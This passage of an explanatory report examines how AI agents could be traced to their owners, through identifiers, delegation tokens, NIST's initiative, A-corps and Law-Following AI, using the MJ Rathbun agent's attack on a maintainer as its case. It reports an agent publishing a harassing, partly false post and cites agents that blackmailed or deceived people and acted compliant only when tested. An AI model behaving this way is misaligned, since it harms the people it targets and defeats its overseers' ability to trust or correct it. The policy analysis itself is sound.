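Criminal charges against the developer are even less likely. Just Security compares two American prosecutions. Executives of the advertising site Backpage were convicted after staff edited prostitution advertisements to disguise them. Prosecutors dropped their case against FedEx, which had allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after several warnings, but had treated the pharmacies like its other customers. A developer that sells the same model to everyone looks more like FedEx than Backpage.

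If the agent hired a worker, that worker may be the only person the police can identify. Krook warns that the police would then have a strong incentive to find a way to blame the worker, who may know less about the crime than anyone else involved.

Shambaugh at least has the operator's admission that the agent was theirs. In a California court, AB 316 would stop the operator from arguing in their defence that the agent had acted alone. Shambaugh could sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court to order GitHub to disclose the account's registration details. If those details were false and didn't help identify the operator, the case would probably end before the operator needed a defence.

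## Proposals to trace AI agents to their owners

Several proposals would give victims a surer way than a "John Doe" lawsuit to identify the person behind an AI agent. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call the aim "thin identity", meaning that every action of an AI agent is connected to a human principal. They compare it to the "know your customer" rules that require banks to verify their clients' identities so that investigators can trace a payment to a person. Identifying the person does not establish that they are liable, but a court cannot consider their liability until someone has identified them.

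Arbel and colleagues also want "thick identity", which would sort AI agents into stable units with coherent goals so that the law could penalise the software itself. They think this is harder and more urgent than tracing agents to their owners, because even a careful owner cannot foresee everything an agent will do. A target of harassment mainly needs "thin identity", which would link the agent to a person who can take the post down and pay for the damage.

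They expect people to resist being traced. Anyone who uses an AI agent risks liability for what it does, so even honest users have some reason to prefer agents that are hard to link to them. Hiding is also easy, because starting another copy of a model takes far less effort than stealing an identity or setting up a shell company. In their fictional example, a household asks its AI assistant for faster internet, and months later the FBI reports that the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The logs list a "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" that nobody admits to running, and several of the other agents involved no longer exist.

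### How an identifier would work

*IDs for AI Systems* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier that other people can use to look up information about it. No single standard had become dominant by mid-2026, according to Forkast's *What is agent identity*. Any scheme must specify who issues the identifier, what it connects, who checks it and who can learn the owner's name.

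An issuer first checks the identity of the agent's owner, then gives the agent a credential. The issuer could be the owner's company, the developer of the model, a commercial identity service or a public registry. Some businesses already do this for their own software. In April 2026, the identity company Okta began general sales of a service that treats AI agents as distinct identities and looks for unregistered ones. How reliably a credential links an agent to its owner depends on the issuer's check. If the issuer accepts any working email address, the credential connects the agent only to that address.

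The credential then has to connect the agent to Ana and to what she has allowed it to do. Tobin South and colleagues call this "authenticated delegation". Ana authorises the agent to act for her within set limits, and the agent presents proof of that authority with its own credential. The proof is usually a token, a piece of signed data that a website can verify. Arbel and colleagues give examples of tokens that let an agent inspect network settings but not change them, or spend up to $100. If the agent gives part of the job to another agent, it can issue a narrower token, so that investigators can follow the chain back to Ana. South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* treats such repeated delegation as a separate use case. It does the same for agents that act for several users at once, which may have no single owner to find.

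The website that receives the agent's request then checks the signature and whether the token covers the action. This protects people only if the website refuses requests that fail the check. A bank has good reason to refuse an unsigned payment order, because it could lose money. A blog host loses little by publishing an unsigned insult and might lose customers by turning people away.

Someone needs the power to identify an agent's owner. In one option, which works like a car's number plate, the website receives only a number, the issuer keeps the owner's name, and a court can order the issuer to disclose it. A public register would be simpler for victims, who could look up the owner without a lawyer, but anyone who wanted to harass the owner could use it too.

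These steps mainly defeat an owner's claim that the agent isn't theirs. A token that lets the agent publish posts shows that Ana allowed it to publish, but not that she wanted anyone attacked. Arbel and colleagues point out that signed actions leave a lasting record of who authorised what, but "authorised" here means only that the agent held a valid key. To test a claim by Ana that she never told the agent to attack anyone, investigators would also need her messages to it, in a form she could not have altered.

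### NIST's work on agent identity

The main official effort in the United States is the AI Agent Standards Initiative of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government body whose technical guidance many companies follow. Its work on identity began in February 2026 with a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The paper asks how AI agents could log "their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner", and how to connect those actions to a human's authorisation. Reliable logs connected to a human in this way would have settled much of the argument over MJ Rathbun.

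However, the paper limits the project's first effort to agents that businesses run on systems they control, which excludes "external agents from untrusted sources." MJ Rathbun was such an agent, as nearly any agent that harasses strangers would be. Later rounds might cover public-facing agents and those that individuals run.

Drawing on public comments, NIST's *Back to the Future* reported in August that people often give AI agents their own passwords, which may leave a website unable to tell the agent from the person. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, bound to whoever operates it. It concedes that this is harder with consumers' agents, because the businesses that deal with them have little or no control over how the agents identify themselves. The FIDO standards body is in the early stages of developing credentials that would bind an agent to its user. NIST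 expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also the easy one.

NIST also warns against relying too much on human approval. Users who are repeatedly asked for permission learn to click "allow" without reading, so their approvals prove little about what they knew. MJ Rathbun's operator told the agent to stop asking. A rule requiring approval for every post would have made it harder for the operator to deny knowing about the attack, but they might well have approved it without reading it.

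The project's latest stage is a blog post of 27 October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second in NIST's series on the subject, so the project is still closer to principles than to a system that GitHub could install. In August, the intelligence official Doug Cossa said that the US government had no unified system across agencies for establishing the identities of its own AI agents, according to *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026).

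Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform combines software controls on an agent's identity and authority with optional monitoring in hardware, as Jadhav (2026) reports in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*. Such products suit owners who want to keep their own agents in check, but an owner who wants to stay hidden will not buy one.

### Companies that AI agents run

Arbel and colleagues propose going beyond identifiers by creating a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, owned by people and run by AI agents. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. Its owners would have to disclose their identities, and a change of owner would take effect only once it was on public record.

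Each A-corp would have a secure certificate, and anything an AI agent did with that certificate would count as the company's act. The company could not argue that an agent had exceeded its instructions, or use the excuse that California's privacy committee expected owners to try, that the software had acted outside the scope of its duties. A victim could also sue without working out which of several agents had written a post.

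The owner would normally lose no more than they had put into the company. A court could make them pay more if they had underfunded the company, mixed its funds with their own, used it to hide a fraud or ordered the wrongdoing themselves. But to prove that the owner gave the order, the victim would need the same missing evidence as before. Arbel and colleagues prefer limited liability partly because it would attract users, but they would accept stricter rules if experience showed a need for them. They do not expect enough people to use A-corps voluntarily, and suggest governments may eventually have to require them for capable agents.

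The proposal would work better for tracing agents in commerce than agents used for abuse. An A-corp that acts without its certificate has legally "done nothing", so a bank or supplier would insist on seeing the certificate. A lie on a blog harms its target even if it is unsigned, so a harasser would leave the certificate off, and the victim would still have to find an unknown person.

Employers traditionally control workers through incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that these methods may not work well on software that acts at great speed and scale and makes decisions nobody can interpret. Kolt still supports new technical and legal infrastructure to make AI agents more visible. A complete record of an agent's actions could help a victim afterwards, even if no owner could have read it in time to prevent the harm.

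### Law-Following AI

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues instead propose that developers build AI agents that refuse to break the law, even when breaking it would benefit their principals. They call agents without this restraint "AI henchmen". Tracing an agent to its owner matters much less if the agent will not carry out an unlawful attack.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) describes a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues and its weaknesses. The proposal starts from the law on human agents, under which employees and representatives must obey the law whatever their principals want. This stops principals from profiting by pushing harm onto others. O'Keefe and colleagues would place similar duties on AI agents without granting them rights, and would combine penalties after a violation with checks before release. The checks would be strictest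 for high-risk uses, especially by governments.

In the die-roll experiments, people refused to cheat far more often than GPT-4 did, so principals who replace people with software escape a restraint. The proposal would restore only part of that restraint, because a person who refuses can also go to a journalist, while the record of a refusal by a model on a private machine stays in the principal's own files.

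One legal objection is that software cannot have duties because it is not a person. Hernandez Delgado considers this the easier problem, since Spanish law already allows investment funds and communities of property owners to be sued or fined even though they have no legal personality. British unit trusts are similar. An AI agent could likewise have money set aside to pay fines, and a regulator could withdraw its licence to use computing power. But this depends on someone registering the agent and providing the money, which an anonymous harasser would not do.

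It is harder to decide what following the law means. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that law is a more democratic standard than values chosen by a few developers. Hernandez Delgado answers that laws can be out of date, favour dominant groups and conflict across borders. Such conflict is serious for influence operations, because a police force may consider it lawful to silence dissidents abroad. Much propaganda is also legal almost everywhere.

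An agent that follows the letter of the law may also look for the closest legal alternative to a forbidden act, such as a string of insinuations in place of a false accusation. To follow the spirit of the law, the agent would need to judge what a rule is for, which brings back the moral disagreements that the proposal was meant to avoid.

The technical objection is that developers cannot yet make any such restraint reliable. A model might obey the law when it detects that it is being tested, then behave differently in use. Hernandez Delgado calls this "performative compliance" and cites experiments from 2025 in which AI agents blackmailed or deceived people without being told to. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that current methods cannot reliably produce law-following agents. Hernandez Delgado suggests a benchmark to detect changes in behaviour between contexts, training that makes lawful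 conduct part of how a model describes itself, and monitoring after release.

Even an unreliable refusal is useful because it slows an attack and may deter a hesitant principal. But a law-following model would have the same trouble as Claude recognising a campaign when an operator requests it in harmless-looking parts.

### The MJ Rathbun attack under each proposal

The proposals would have helped Scott Shambaugh, the maintainer whom MJ Rathbun attacked, in quite different ways.

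| Proposal | What Shambaugh might have gained | What would have remained in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| An identifier that GitHub required | A way to the operator's name, through the issuer | Whether the operator ordered the attack |
| Authenticated delegation with protected message logs | Proof of what the operator had told the agent | Whether the operator hoped for an attack without asking for one |
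| An A-corp | A company to sue and a publicly named owner | Whether the company had any money |
| NIST's first project | Nothing, because it excludes such agents | Everything that is in doubt now |
| Law-Following AI | Possibly no attack, or a milder one | Whether the agent would have recognised the post as unlawful |

If Shambaugh had known the operator's name, he could have sued in California, where the operator could not have used the agent's autonomy as a defense. He might not have needed to sue, because an operator who knew that GitHub could identify them would have had a strong reason to take the post down within hours instead of letting the agent run for another six days. Such an operator might also have read the agent's posts from the start.

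However, GitHub would have needed to enforce the requirement. Matplotlib already expected a human to take responsibility for each contribution, and the operator's agent submitted code anyway. The attack appeared on a blog, so a rule covering only code submissions would not have applied to it, but the agent linked to the post from its GitHub account, which would have connected the post to that account.

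The protected logs would have been the most useful addition, because they would have given Shambaugh a trustworthy copy of the transcripts that the operator never released.

A law-following agent might have left out the invented details, since false statements of fact can be defamatory. Much of the rest was opinion about Shambaugh's motives, and American law largely protects opinion. The agent could therefore have obeyed the law and still published a long, unpleasant post about him.

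### A state that wants to stay hidden

All of these proposals work better against a careless hobbyist than against a government. A state that runs an open-weight model on its own computers does not need an account with the developer, so its agents would not carry an identifier issued by the developer. Platforms could still require an identifier from another issuer. Law-following training is easier to defeat, because anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to refuse less.

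When an account is stolen, the identifier is genuine but the person using it is not the owner. NIST notes that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in settings files and logs, and that anyone who obtains an ordinary token can use it. Tokens that expire quickly give a thief less time to use them. Another safeguard requires the sender to prove possession of a separate key, without which a copied token is useless. Neither safeguard helps much if the thief controls the owner's whole computer.

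A state can also pay someone to register as the owner. The Ghanaian staff who posted for the Internet Research Agency could have registered under their real names and passed every check. Investigators would then be able to trace the agent only as far as the contractor, just as Anthropic's records led only as far as the French agency LKM. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner may be abroad, dead, penniless or hard to find. A hostile government could also issue identifiers for people who do not exist, unless platforms refused to accept them.

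False registrations still create evidence. A thousand owners who all registered in the same week might look as odd as the Russian intelligence officers' consecutively numbered passports. Checks also raise the price of large campaigns. If a convincing false owner cost $50, the Turkish company BBS would have needed $50,000 for its 1,000 fake accounts, which a government could easily pay. The same cost per account might have stopped the lone operator in Bangladesh from running a large network. Tracing could therefore reduce the number of influence operations but leave the best-funded ones in place.

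### What tracing would cost

Some people with good reasons to publish anonymously will use AI agents to do it. A Chinese dissident, for example, might have an agent translate posts and answer readers. If an issuer holds the dissident's name, the police can get it by hacking the issuer, bribing its staff or demanding the record. A rule that only a court can unmask an owner protects people mainly where courts are independent. The public register of owners that Arbel and colleagues propose for A-corps would reveal names without even a court order.

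Records that help a company trace a rogue AI agent would also help it identify a whistleblower. An employee might use an agent to sort through documents that show wrongdoing and send them to a regulator. If the employer issued the agent's identifier, it has the employee's name and the agent's log, and can read both without a court order. NIST's first project focuses on this kind of workplace system.

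An identifier that stays the same everywhere would let companies and governments follow an agent's owner from one website to another. They could see, for example, that the same person's agent had booked a clinic appointment, read about a union and written to a politician. Using a different identifier on each website would prevent this, but it would also make it harder to notice that one person was running hundreds of personas. The issuer could still link the identifiers to their owner, which would give it a great deal of power.

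Finally, better tracing makes being framed more damaging. If a thief uses Ana's key to attack a critic, the attack carries a valid signature that points to Ana. Moltbook's exposed database, which let people post as any agent on the site, shows that this is a practical worry. Under a literal reading of the A-corp rule, Ana's company would be responsible for whatever the thief did with its certificate.

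Deterring guilty owners could increase the share of signed attacks that are traced to innocent ones. Suppose owners carry out 90 of every 100 signed attacks, and thieves using stolen keys carry out the other 10. If tracing deters 80 of the owners' attacks but none of the thieves', 20 attacks remain, and half of them point to an innocent person. These figures are invented, but owners have more reason than thieves to fear tracing, because the signature identifies the owner. A court should therefore treat a valid signature as a reason to ask the owner for an explanation, not as proof of guilt. It should also allow for owners who cannot prove that someone stole their key.

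### Older measures of the same kind

Governments, banks and courts have used versions of most of these ideas against human intermediaries.

| Proposal | Closest measure against human proxies | What people have tried so far |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers with verified owners | Publicly naming a sponsor, and banks' checks on customers | Bank checks are routine; some companies identify their own AI agents |
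| Authenticated delegation | Proving a sponsor's instructions, as in the Nicaragua case | Apps already use limited tokens; tamper-proof records of an agent's instructions are still an open problem |
| A-corps | Company registers and sanctions on named firms | Registers and sanctions are common; A-corps exist only on paper |
| Platforms that must check identifiers | Due diligence by states that host proxies | Some states accept the duty; common standards for strangers' AI agents are still in development |
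| Law-Following AI | Intermediaries who refuse unlawful orders | Commercial models refuse some requests; legal duties for the software itself are untested |

A platform with a duty similar to due diligence would have to act against an abusive agent before anyone had established who owned it or what the owner wanted. It could suspend the account and keep the evidence, much as Shambaugh asked GitHub to do. This would help a victim even if the agent could be traced only to a false name.

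The clearest test of refusal was the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, which apparently went ahead after ChatGPT declined to help. The refusal was useful mainly because OpenAI had a record of the request. Outsiders would have no such record if a law-following model refused a request on a private machine.
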